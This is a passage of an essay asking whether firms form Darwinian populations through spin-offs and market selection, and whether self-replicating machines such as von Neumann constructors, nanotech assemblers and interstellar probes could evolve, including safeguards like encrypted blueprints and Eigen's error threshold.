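### Do the best firms have the most offspring?

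Selection also requires successful firms to leave more offspring than others, but there was little sign of this among the law firms. Phillips estimated each firm's risk of failure and checked whether it predicted the founding of new firms, because he wanted to rule out the possibility that lawyers were leaving to escape failing firms. He found no significant relationship, which also means that healthy firms had no clear reproductive advantage.

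In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, the economist Steven Klepper (2009) found a stronger link in two other industries by tracing the origins of American carmakers and makers of integrated circuits. He called a new firm a spin-off if a founder had worked for another firm in the same industry. Carmakers that had recently produced a leading make had more spin-offs than other carmakers, and chip makers with larger market shares had more than those with smaller shares. Olds Motor Works had as many spin-offs as General Motors in a much shorter time, and three of the Olds spin-offs became leaders of the industry. Fairchild Semiconductor accounted for 24 of the 91 chip spin-offs that Klepper identified.

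The offspring of leading firms also lasted longer. Nine car spin-offs had a leading parent and started with very large amounts of capital, and their annual risk of leaving the industry was 87% lower than that of otherwise similar firms. Klepper reads their large starting capital as a sign of inherited competence. It could also mean that investors trusted people from famous companies, in which case the offspring inherited a reputation rather than a routine. The reduction was 84% for chip spin-offs from top-20 firms, but Klepper notes that this figure may overstate the advantage, because he could trace parentage fully only for the larger chip makers. *Scaling Production*, a re-examination of how Detroit became the centre of car making, objects that his explanation relies mainly on how long firms survived.

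More successful firms don't always have more spin-offs. Texas Instruments consistently had a larger market share than Fairchild but far fewer spin-offs. One possible reason is that California, unlike Texas, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. In the disk drive industry, *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal et al., 2004) found that firms strong in both technology and bringing new products to market had fewer spin-offs than firms strong in only one. It suggests that engineers leave when their employer won't use their ideas. If so, good management may make firms reproduce less, and the selection term of the Price equation for good management could be small or even negative.

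### Inherited routines or able founders?

Good firms can have good offspring without inheritance, because successful firms attract able people, who tend to found successful firms. *Spin-offs*, a study of the early American car industry, explains departures without appealing to copied routines. Employees leave either when they discover they are good entrepreneurs or when they learn their employer's prospects are bad. The second motive should make spin-offs more common around the time weak parent firms close. This was true in the car data, although Phillips had found no sign of it among law firms.

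The best way to separate the two explanations is to look for likeness in things that ability doesn't determine. A talented engineer could succeed with many kinds of product, so it is some evidence of inheritance if the engineer's new firm makes the same kind as the old one. Klepper tried this with monolithic circuits, which are made on a single piece of semiconductor. Fairchild led in these circuits, and 92% of Silicon Valley firms made them when they entered the industry, compared with 47% of firms elsewhere. But almost every spin-off he could identify made them, and so did the parents, so he couldn't compare the offspring of different kinds of parent. He reports, however, that a companion study with narrower product types found that spin-offs were significantly more likely to make the types their parents made.

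Studies of other industries have found similar results. Agarwal and colleagues criticised earlier research, including Phillips's, for assuming inheritance instead of testing it. They compared what parents and offspring knew, and found that a parent's know-how when the founder left predicted both the offspring's know-how and its survival. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, examined every firm that entered the laser industry up to 1994, and also concluded that spin-offs inherit knowledge that shapes them when they are founded. Product knowledge seems to pass from firm to firm fairly reliably, but there is less evidence about whether a founder can also reproduce the way a whole organisation works.

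Founders may not want to copy the firm they left. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) explains spin-offs as the result of disagreements, so a new firm may exist because its founder wanted to do something that the parent wouldn't. In 1980, four of Fairchild's spin-offs held 32% of the semiconductor market, while Fairchild held 7% and had never held more than 13%. Klepper admits that these spin-offs must have done some things differently, and that his theory doesn't explain what. In his model, a spin-off can be as competent as its parent or less so, but never more. That may explain why good firms clustered around Detroit, but not how later firms became better than Olds.

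### Firms without parents

An industry's heredity also depends on how many of its firms have parents. In the model of blurred copying described earlier, the total gain from selection levels off at h/(1 − h) times the gain from one generation, where h is the fraction of an advantage that new firms keep. If firms without parents in the industry start from the baseline, h can be no higher than the share of new firms that have a parent, even if those firms copy their parents perfectly. The shares below come from Phillips and Klepper, but the ceilings calculated from them are only an illustration.

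| New firms | Share with a parent in the industry | Ceiling if offspring copy perfectly | Ceiling if offspring keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All carmakers, to 1925 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Silicon Valley law firms | 27% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Detroit carmakers | 48% | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Larger Silicon Valley chip makers | 95% | 17.7 | 0.90 |

(The ceilings are in units of one generation's gain.)

On these assumptions, the steady arrival of newcomers would keep the average law firm's total gain below what one round of selection provides. Nearly all the chip makers descended from other chip makers, so their gains are limited by how accurately firms copy their parents. The table probably understates the possible gains, because the baseline may rise and a lawyer from San Francisco may bring useful routines that Phillips's definition of a parent ignores. A single line of descent could also improve more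 than the average. Still, the difference between law firms and chip makers suggests that the answer for corporations will vary by industry.

### Copying within one company

Some companies work hard to copy accurately. In a 2001 paper on replication as a business strategy, Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski described chains, such as McDonald's, that first work out which features of a successful outlet are worth copying and then reproduce them in hundreds of places. Under its "Copy Exactly!" programme, Intel develops a manufacturing process in one factory and has its other factories match the equipment, settings and procedures, including details with no known effect. Its engineers can't be sure which details matter, so it is safer to copy them all. This partly answers the objection that people copy business plans loosely. They can copy closely when they have full access to the original and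 a reason to make the effort.

The copies may not form a population under selection. Intel's programme is meant to remove the variation between factories that selection would need. Restaurants in a chain vary a little, but a successful one doesn't produce more restaurants like itself, because head office decides what to copy. The Big Mac began in 1967 as one franchisee's idea in Pennsylvania, and McDonald's put it on menus across the United States the next year. It spread because managers chose it, much as Muir chose which families of hens would breed.

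Selection is easier to find if the population includes the outlets of rival chains. Each new outlet inherits its chain's template, and profitable templates get more outlets. If two chains start with 100 outlets each, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will have 72% of their combined outlets after 20 years. This meets Lewontin's conditions, and the templates are copied with high fidelity. But each chain, like the aspen grove, is growing more than it is reproducing. The example also has only two templates, and neither improves unless someone at head office redesigns it.

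Accurate copying can also harm a firm when conditions change. Brahm and Poblete (2024), in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, modelled a firm whose members can either copy colleagues or put in more effort to work out a new method. Members can't easily tell whether changed conditions have made the old method obsolete. Encouraging them to help one another learn makes copying easier and improves performance up to a point. Beyond that, too few members look for new methods, and performance falls. Because the copying is between members of one firm, the model describes how a firm keeps its routines but not how another firm inherits them.

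### Are these Darwinian populations?

Organisational ecology, which Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded in the 1970s, studies how kinds of organisation become more or less common. Its practitioners describe it as Darwinian. The philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz disputed this in 2009. John Lemos replied in defence of organisational evolution, and Reydon and Scholz answered him the following year.

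Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, object first to how organizational ecologists define a population. They group organisations by form, for example all breweries. A brewery that turns into something else leaves the population by definition, so the population can't evolve into anything new. Biologists instead group organisms by descent and mating, so a lineage counts as unbroken even when the descendants of fish become land animals. These ties also limit the inflow of outside traits that would dilute a useful new trait before it spread.

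The management scholar Denise Dollimore accepted the criticism of definitions by form but did not accept the conclusion. In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, Dollimore argued that firms can form Darwinian populations if routines are the replicators and firms the interactors, provided that researchers specify how inheritance works. Reydon and Scholz conceded that routines might be replicators, but replied that interactors must reproduce their kind for selection to accumulate small improvements, and that organisations "do not breed at all". In a second reply, *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2014), which has the same main title as theirs, Dollimore answered that studies of business populations have already found suitable interactors.

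The evidence is against Reydon and Scholz on whether firms reproduce. The law firms Phillips studied had offspring, and offspring whose founders had been name partners resembled their parents more closely than other offspring did, in their areas of law and in the number of junior lawyers per partner. Reydon and Scholz have a better case on dilution, since 73% of the law firms had no local parent. The larger Silicon Valley chip makers come much closer to a community linked by descent. Researchers could meet the objection about definitions by grouping firms by genealogy, as Klepper did with Fairchild's descendants. Whether a population is Darwinian then becomes a matter of degree, as it is on Godfrey-Smith's map.

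Hodgson and Knudsen defend generalised Darwinism, the view that variation, inheritance and selection apply to any population of complex entities that compete to survive, even though the details differ. Other economists accept that economies evolve but think Darwin's theory is the wrong model. Ulrich Witt starts instead from how people transform an economy from within by creating novelties, some of which spread. In his view, economic change continues biological evolution in the sense that natural selection shaped the human mind, but it has its own mechanisms. Christian Cordes takes a similar view. Both stress that people can foresee failure and change course before it happens, so the variation available for the market to select from already reflects what people expect to succeed.

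That objection doesn't rule out selection, since breeders also supply variation on purpose, but it does affect how much selection explains. If managers drop a bad routine before it harms the firm, the industry improves without any firm failing or leaving fewer offspring. Hodgson and Knudsen could call this selection among routines, but the explanation would depend almost entirely on how managers learn, which Darwin's principles do very little to explain.

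### What a measurement would have to show

A convincing study of heredity would track particular practices, such as how a firm sets pay or tests its products, and not just survival. It would have to show that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated firms that opened in the same place and year, because firms that start together face the same customers and laws. It would also have to account for what founders were like before they joined the parent, as Phillips did for the promotion of women, and for the clients and money they took with them when they left.

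Following a practice into a third generation would also help to distinguish inheritance from a shared environment. If offspring keep half of a parent's difference from other firms, and nothing else makes relatives alike, the next generation should keep about a quarter. If grandchildren resembled their grandparents almost as closely as they resembled their parents, that would suggest that the family shared a market or a home town. Phillips and Klepper compared firms only with their parents, so they couldn't apply this test.

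Finally, firms with the practice would have to leave more offspring because of it. As the disk-drive firms suggest, a practice that keeps talented employees content could make a firm more profitable but leave it with fewer descendants.

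## How strongly does the market select among firms?

A profitable firm can grow even if it has few descendants, while firms that lose money shrink or close. Economists have appealed to this kind of selection since the 1950s, mainly to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, but they did not measure its strength until much later.

### Acting as if

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) argues that managers can't deliberately maximise profit when the future is uncertain, because every action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. One plan may offer a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin, and aiming to maximise profit doesn't settle which is better. But firms don't need to maximise profit to survive. They stay in business if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended.

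Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict this without knowing anything about the travellers. In the same way, suppose wages rise and every manager insists that the firm hasn't changed its workforce. Firms that happen to use more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry comes to use less labour although nobody decided that it should.

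Alchian was careful not to overstate what market selection achieves. The market can only pick from what firms have tried, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Luck can also look like skill. In an example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the score is level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how many companies started at the same time.

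Milton Friedman dropped most of this caution in 1953. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) recounts, he argued that businesses whose behaviour happens to match what would maximise profit will prosper and expand while others lose resources, whether their managers act from habit, by chance or for any other reason. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, much as one might predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player can solve the equations. His argument requires the surviving firms to be close to the best possible, whereas Alchian had claimed only that better firms displace worse ones.

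The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's analogy in 1952 for leaving out human motives and deliberate decisions. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, shows that she also had a political worry, which was that talk of natural selection gives the growth of big firms an "aura of naturalness". She cited John D. Rockefeller's remark that a large business grows merely by the survival of the fittest. In a rejoinder the next year, which Garcia Gojon (2023) discusses in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, she added that Alchian had assumed intense competition without explaining it. That seems right. Animals compete because they have more young than can survive, but firms compete because people who want profits keep starting and expanding them. Selection among firms may not need anyone to choose the best method, but it does need people who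 are trying to make money. (Penrose later told Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion of evolutionary explanations.)

Sidney Winter, who later developed the theory of routines with Richard Nelson, examined Friedman's reasoning in a dissertation he finished in 1964. He built simple models of an industry under selection. As Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, whether the firms ended up maximising profit depended on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. One of them, which Friedman's remark about chance obscures, is that each firm's behaviour persists. This is the requirement of heredity again, this time within a single firm. Suppose firms set their prices each year by tossing a coin, and those that get heads make money and expand. The next year they toss again, and about half of the previous winners get tails.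 Resources have moved to the firms that were right, but the industry is no more likely to be right than before.

Selection also requires efficient firms to turn their profits into growth. If the owners withdraw the profits instead, inefficient rivals can keep their customers. Friedman's essay is still much better known than Winter's reply, as Hodgson (1994) observed in *Optimisation and Evolution*, but Winter's argument is stronger. The "as if" claim is a prediction about particular industries and can be wrong. David Sloan Wilson makes a similar complaint in *A Tale of Two Classics*, where he compares Friedman with biologists who assume that a trait is an adaptation without testing the idea.

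### Splitting productivity growth

To measure selection, economists often start from an industry's average productivity, roughly the output per worker, with each firm weighted by its share of the industry's workers. This average can rise because firms improve or because the more productive firms employ a larger share of the workers.

| | Share before | Share after | Productivity before | Productivity after |
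|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 45% | 100 | 102 |
| Firm B | 50% | 55% | 120 | 122 |
| Industry average | | | 110 | 113 |

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, separate the two with this formula, in which the averages are over the two years and one adds up the results for all firms:

change in industry average = sum of (average share × change in productivity) + sum of (change in share × average productivity)

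The first part, 0.475 × 2 + 0.525 × 2 = 2, measures improvement within firms. The second, −0.05 × 101 + 0.05 × 121 = 1, measures selection between them. So selection accounts for a third of the growth.

This is almost the Price equation, with each firm's later self treated as its offspring. Firm A's share is multiplied by 0.9 and firm B's by 1.1. Selection again contributes 1 and transmission 2. Transmission is positive here because firms learn, whereas in the earlier examples it mostly measured losses from poor copying. The two methods differ slightly when one firm improves more than the other. If firm B had improved by 4 and firm A not at all, the industry average would have risen by 3.2. Selection would account for 1.0 of that under Price's formula and 1.1 under the formula above, which counts half of the gain from firm B improving and growing at once as selection.

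### Selection among surviving firms

Dosi and colleagues applied the formula to 36,144 manufacturing firms, mostly for the years 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. A negative figure means that workers moved, on balance, to less productive firms. The more market-oriented American and British economies showed no sign of stronger selection. Selection in the same industry also varied between countries. In textiles, it accounted for 57% of the growth in France but made a negative contribution in the other three countries.

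Shares of workers may be the wrong measure, since firms compete for customers and an efficient firm can sell more without hiring anyone. The same study therefore also measured how well productivity explains sales growth. In the median industry, it explained between 14% and 19% of the differences in growth, depending on the country.

Nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity rather than its level. Sales growth is about 0.2 points higher when productivity is 1% higher this year, but about 0.2 points lower when productivity was 1% higher last year. A firm that has just become 10% more productive can thus expect about two points of extra growth, while one that has been 10% more productive than its rivals for years can expect roughly none. Even the link with recent changes may overstate selection, because a sudden rush of orders would raise both a firm's sales and its output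 per worker.

Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found much the same in France and Italy. More efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but efficiency and profit had little connection with growth. Selection seems to lose much of its force at the step from profit to expansion, which Friedman took for granted.

### Entry and exit

These figures cover only firms that were present in consecutive years, and selection may be harshest on the others. If a firm with 10% of an industry's workers and a productivity of 80 closes, and a new firm with a productivity of 115 hires all its workers, the industry average rises by 3.5, which is more than the whole change in the example of firms A and B.

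About half of new firms die within five years, according to research that Dosi and colleagues review. Studies disagree about how much this turnover adds to productivity. Some found little effect in the United States and Israel, while a Canadian study found a larger one. Dosi and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because a firm missing from their data may have closed or may have failed to report.

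In two other studies, turnover plays a much bigger part. Disney, Haskel and Heden (2003) attributed about half of the growth in labour productivity at British factories between 1980 and 1992 to openings, closures and shifts in market share. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) attributed nearly all of the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s to more productive shops displacing less productive ones. But many of the new British factories belonged to companies that were closing worse ones elsewhere, and many of the new American shops belonged to national chains. Managers chose which sites to close and what to open instead, so these studies count some decisions made inside firms as turnover.

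### Why bad firms last

If firm B kept gaining on firm A at the same rate, it would have 88% of the workers after ten periods and 98% after twenty. Strong selection should therefore close productivity gaps quickly unless something keeps reopening them. But the gaps are large. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of the research reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Productive factories also tend to stay productive. In the British data of Dosi and colleagues, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. Some of the British gap is due to machinery, which Syverson's comparison takes into account.

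In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen examined whether management helps explain these gaps. Their team interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as setting targets and dealing with poor performance. Very badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak, and among family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

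Competition might produce this pattern by driving badly managed firms out of business or by pressuring their managers to improve, and only the first is selection. We can't distinguish the two from a single round of scores. Either way, the badly managed firms in the survey were still in business when their managers were interviewed.

Selection can also favour the wrong firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* introduces a paper in which Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model firms whose results depend on skill and luck. If luck tends to last from one year to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best results come increasingly from luck over time, and selection can end up working against the most skilled firms. The same introduction describes William Barnett's argument that size and standing protect large organisations from failure. A small firm without that protection survives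 only if it competes well, so the large survivors can be the weaker competitors.

### How companies die

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, traced more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They estimated a half-life of about ten years, and the death rate hardly depended on age. (Counting only companies that had died by 2009 gives seven years, which is too low because it leaves out the long-lived ones.)

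A half-life of ten years means that 6.7% of companies die each year. Of 1,000 companies, 500 are left after ten years, 250 after twenty, about 31 after fifty and one after a century. Because the rate is constant, a company that has lasted fifty years is no more likely to last another ten than one that has lasted five.

A death rate that stays flat as companies age is surprising if the market steadily removes the weak ones. Suppose that half of all new companies have a 10% chance of dying each year and the other half have a 3% chance. The overall death rate starts at 6.5%. The weaker companies die sooner, so after twenty years they make up only 18% of the survivors, and the rate has fallen to 4.3%. A flat rate suggests that companies don't differ much in how durable they are, that the differences don't last, or that ageing raises each company's risk of dying enough to offset the loss of the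 weaker ones. Ageing is a plausible explanation, since older organisations may accumulate rules, or become so well suited to one set of conditions that they suffer when conditions change.

Death is also an imperfect measure of company failure. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. A company may be bought because it is struggling or because a rival values it. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count as failure, roughly one listed company in 190 fails each year, though some of the 28% of deaths with the cause "other" may also be failures.

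Companies have usually survived for some time before they list on the stock market, so much of the selection may already have happened. Several studies of other kinds of firm have found higher death rates among young firms than old ones. Sociologists call this the liability of newness, and some researchers take it as evidence of selection.

### Change by replacement

In a 1984 paper, the organisational ecologists Hannan and Freeman argued that selection itself makes organisations resist change. They reasoned that customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organisations manage this by doing things the same way every day, which also makes them hard to reorganise. Trying to change core features, such as the mission or main technology, disrupts these routines and can raise the risk of failure. If conditions change faster than organisations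 can, a population changes mainly because new organisations replace old ones.

IBM was slow to adapt to changes in the computer market, but it did adapt. Besley and Persson (2017), in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, report that in 1980 the company still had 62% of the mainframe market, but its share of the whole computer market had fallen from 60% to 32% in ten years, partly because it had missed the growth of minicomputers. In their model, junior managers tend to adopt the values of whichever group of senior managers seems to be doing better. A culture can therefore persist after it has stopped helping the firm, and two firms in the same market can settle into different cultures. IBM did eventually bring out a personal computer. By then, selection had reduced its market share by nearly half but had not put it out of business.

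Dosi and colleagues, however, found that most productivity growth came from within surviving firms. This can be reconciled with Hannan and Freeman's finding if firms improve at what they already do but rarely become a different kind of organisation. A mainframe maker can raise its output per worker every year and still be making only mainframes when customers want something else. The replacement of firms may therefore matter more for new kinds of organisation than for ordinary gains in efficiency.

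Market selection can also take a very long time. In 1994, Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison simulated competition between organisations, using values based on real industries. The simulated populations were slow to settle, and a weaker type that gained an early foothold often kept it.

### Competition and trust

Competition between firms could also change how people behave inside them. Cultural group selection could favor trust, because a worker may do better by shirking while a firm full of shirkers does badly. In a 2018 paper in *Science Advances*, Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele found that people trusted others more if they worked in more competitive industries. Trust also rose in American states where competition increased, and among workers who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, participants whose groups faced more competition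 became more trusting.

The paper presents this as support for cultural group selection, in which firms with little trust fail and the norms of the survivors spread. But people may instead learn that cooperating benefits them when their group has rivals. The laboratory result fits this explanation better, since the same people changed their behaviour within a session. The evidence from workers who changed industry is harder to interpret. They too changed as individuals, but they may have been adopting norms that were common in their new industry because less trusting firms had already closed.

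The split used for productivity could help here. Suppose the share of trusting workers in an industry rises from 40% to 46%. If trust rose by six points in every firm, the cause was a change inside firms, such as learning. If trust stayed the same in every firm and the more trusting firms grew or replaced the others, the cause was selection. A real industry would probably show some of each. Even large differences in productivity shift little market share among surviving firms, so for selection to explain much of the rise, differences in trust would probably have to work mainly through closures and new firms.

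## Could self-replicating machines evolve?

Firms copy one another poorly, which limits the adaptations that selection among them can accumulate. A machine that built copies of itself from stored instructions might avoid this problem, because it could copy the instructions as exactly as a computer copies a file.

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann explained how such a machine could work. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. But living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and their descendants have become more complicated over time.

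### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders and "muscles". It carries a description, a long chain of parts that encodes building steps, and it has three units:

- A builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- B copies any description, without following it.
- C controls the other two. It has B make three copies of the description. A uses up one of them to build a new machine, the new machine gets another, and the parent keeps the third.

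If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the machine reproduces. This isn't circular, because A and B work with any description, so an engineer could design them before writing this one.

The separate description makes heredity possible. Suppose the machine also has a unit D that does some other job, such as digging for ore. If D breaks, the machine's offspring still get a normal D, because A builds them from the description. But if an error changes the part of the description that covers D, the offspring have an altered D, and so do all their descendants. An error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann compared changes in D to inheritable mutations, and suggested counting something as self-reproducing only if it can mutate in this way, which would exclude growing crystals.

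In Hull's terms, the description is the replicator and the machine is the interactor. A population of such machines would meet Lewontin's conditions once some changes in D affected how fast the machines reproduced.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build many things, including more assemblers. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), they would carry their plans on board, like von Neumann's machine. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004). This danger, later known as grey goo, doesn't require the machines to evolve, only to multiply faster than people could stop them.

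### What exists today

Nobody appears to have built one of Drexler's assemblers, or a machine of any size that makes all its own parts from raw materials and assembles them into a copy. Engineers have built robots that assemble copies from ready-made modules, but people still make the difficult parts. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a Lego robot that follows lines on the ground, finds four modules and joins them into a working copy. The copy's controller already contains the program, so the parent doesn't pass on any instructions. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, robots that move like inchworms build more robots from a kit that includes control and power blocks.

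Xenobots, small swimming clumps of frog cells, come closer in one respect. In 2021, researchers reported that xenobots push loose cells in their dish into piles, which develop into new xenobots. An AI program then designed a C-shaped parent that produced more generations. In the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, one of the researchers describes a line that reached great-great-grandchildren.

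However, the offspring of the C-shaped parents were balls, so they didn't inherit the shape that made their parents successful. They didn't inherit their parents' genes either, because the researchers supplied the loose cells. Offspring might resemble their parents slightly, for example if large xenobots make large piles. But xenobots make copies with almost no heredity, so even if selection favoured one shape in every generation, the gain would be lost in the next.

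### Designing machines that can't evolve

Anyone who builds a true self-replicator can decide how it handles copying errors. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, which grew out of a 1999 workshop on nanotechnology that Drexler attended, recommend that a device carrying its own blueprint "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

Evolution depends on small changes having small effects, the property that Godfrey-Smith calls continuity. A blueprint with one wrong digit usually describes nearly the same machine, which may work slightly better or worse. With suitable encryption, one wrong digit turns the whole decrypted blueprint into nonsense. Selection then has no slightly different machines to choose between. (The type of encryption matters. With some common ciphers, changing one digit of the encrypted text changes only one digit of the decrypted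 text, which would give no protection.)

A simpler safeguard is for the machine to check its instructions before building anything. It calculates a 256-bit number from them and builds only if the result matches a stored value. An accidentally altered copy has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of passing, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Even with 10²⁴ corrupted copies, the expected number of undetected errors would be about 10⁻⁵³.

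The checking device could itself break. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why a check wouldn't be enough, since it takes fewer resources than encryption. Another commenter replied that a machine with a broken check might still work and pass on altered instructions, while a machine that can't decrypt its instructions can't build anything.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed keeping the instructions out of the machine. In his scheme, a central computer broadcasts simple commands, such as "move your arm one nanometre to the left", to many tiny constructors. Freitas and Merkle call the constructors "gutless wonders" because they can do little more than receive commands and carry them out. Living cells use a similar arrangement, in which the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. A constructor stores no instructions that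 could mutate, and it cannot reproduce once the broadcast stops.

Factories may not need independent replicators. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes factories made of specialised machines, none of which can work on its own. But he accepts that a skilled and determined group could deliberately build replicators that spread in the wild, so the safeguards protect only against accidents, and only if designers use them.

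### How much could selection do in 100 doublings?

Yudkowsky thinks that selection would have little variation to act on even if some errors got through. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, he considers faults that spread without changing the instructions. Suppose a robot arm fails to pick up a carbon atom that belongs in its offspring's arm, and the missing atom makes the offspring's arm fail in the same way. He calls such faults prions, after the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A fault like this might even let a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

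That is an advantage of one part in 100 million. If one machine in a million had the fault, the faulty machines would need about two billion doublings, or 63,000 years, to catch up with the rest. The whole population would run out of material long before then. Growing from a single machine of 10⁻¹⁵ kg to a total of 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass of all life on Earth, is a 10³⁰-fold increase, which takes about 100 doublings, or 28 hours at 1,000 seconds each.

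Yudkowsky chose a very small advantage, but the faulty machines would still be rare with a larger one. If the fault made copying 1% quicker, they would go from one in a million to about two in a million over those 100 doublings. If it made copying 10% quicker, they would reach about 0.2%.

Once the machines had consumed the Earth, hardly any new ones could appear unless old ones broke down and released their material. Diamond is very durable, so Yudkowsky estimates that less than one generation might pass before the Sun dies. This rules out the frequent births that his seven conditions require. The argument is strong as long as the machines don't take one another apart for materials.

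### When one mutation is enough

The commenter who suggested the example of reckless settlers also imagined nanomachines that copy themselves until a circuit switches reproduction off. If a mutation leaves one machine's offspring without a working circuit, they and their descendants keep multiplying, even though nothing complex has evolved.

If the normal machines stop after 40 doublings, there are about a trillion of them, with a total mass of about a gram. A single mutant could then start another 100 doublings. Having few generations doesn't protect against such mutants, because their number depends on the number of births. If one birth in a billion produces such a mutant, a trillion births will produce about a thousand of them.

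The example does not refute Yudkowsky's conditions, but it shows that they are the wrong test for safety when removing a single part is enough to cause a disaster.

Von Neumann's distinction between the machine and its description suggests a partial answer. If the circuit that stops replication breaks in one machine but the instructions are intact, its offspring have working circuits and stop. Only the broken machine keeps replicating, one copy at a time, so the growth isn't exponential. The dangerous errors are errors in the instructions and faults that copy themselves, as prions do. Encryption guards against the first kind. Machines that stop unless they keep receiving a signal would be safer still, since a broken receiver would also stop them.

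Another commenter doubted that designers would use encryption for long. Decrypting the instructions takes effort, and a machine whose instructions can't change can't adapt to new conditions or attackers. The commenter called this a "substantial competitive handicap" and expected people to build machines that evolve. A third commenter replied that fragile machines would at least avoid the arms race that forces living things to devote so much to defence.

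The encryption is meant to stop the machines from adapting, so their inability to adapt could be a flaw only if designers chose to give up the encryption. They might well do so if unprotected machines are cheaper or work better and buyers don't pay for safety. The Foresight Institute's guidelines propose incentives to counter this, such as cheaper insurance for developers who comply. They also warn that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought the guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

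### The error threshold

Leaving out the safeguards doesn't guarantee evolution, because the copying may be too inaccurate. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a set of instructions can be before errors destroy it. Let L be its length in digits and μ the chance of an error in each digit. The chance that a copy is perfect is then (1 − μ)^L, or approximately e^(−μL). Let σ be the number of copies that the original type makes for each copy made by an average altered type. The original keeps its place in the population only if its perfect copies keep up with the altered types:

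σ × e^(−μL) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L ≈ ln(σ)/μ

| Error rate per digit | Maximum length if σ = 2 | Maximum length if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 23,000 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 230 million |

Accuracy matters much more than the original's advantage. The formula treats all altered types as equally bad, so the real limit is higher if many changes are harmless.

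If a machine's blueprint has a billion binary digits and the error rate is one in a million per digit, each copy will have about a thousand errors, and even a tenfold reproductive advantage can't preserve the design. Machines like this would probably break down instead of evolving.

Simple error correction would change that. If each machine carries three copies of its blueprint and uses the majority value for each digit, a mistake gets through only when two copies are wrong in the same place. The error rate falls to about three in a trillion, and the maximum length rises to about 770 billion digits. Only about one blueprint in 330 would contain a new error. The design would survive, and mutations would still appear often enough for selection to act on. Error correction good enough to keep a machine working could therefore also let it evolve, unless the designers add something like encryption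 to stop the remaining errors from producing working machines.

### Space probes that wear out

Much of the modelling of self-replicating machines concerns space probes. A probe could fly to another star, mine an asteroid for materials, build copies of itself and send them on. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) cites an estimate that such probes could visit every star in the Milky Way in as little as ten million years. That is a small fraction of the Earth's age, so if any civilisation had launched probes, we might expect to find one here. Our failure to see any sign of aliens is known as the Fermi paradox, and some proposed solutions rely on the probes making errors when they copy themselves.

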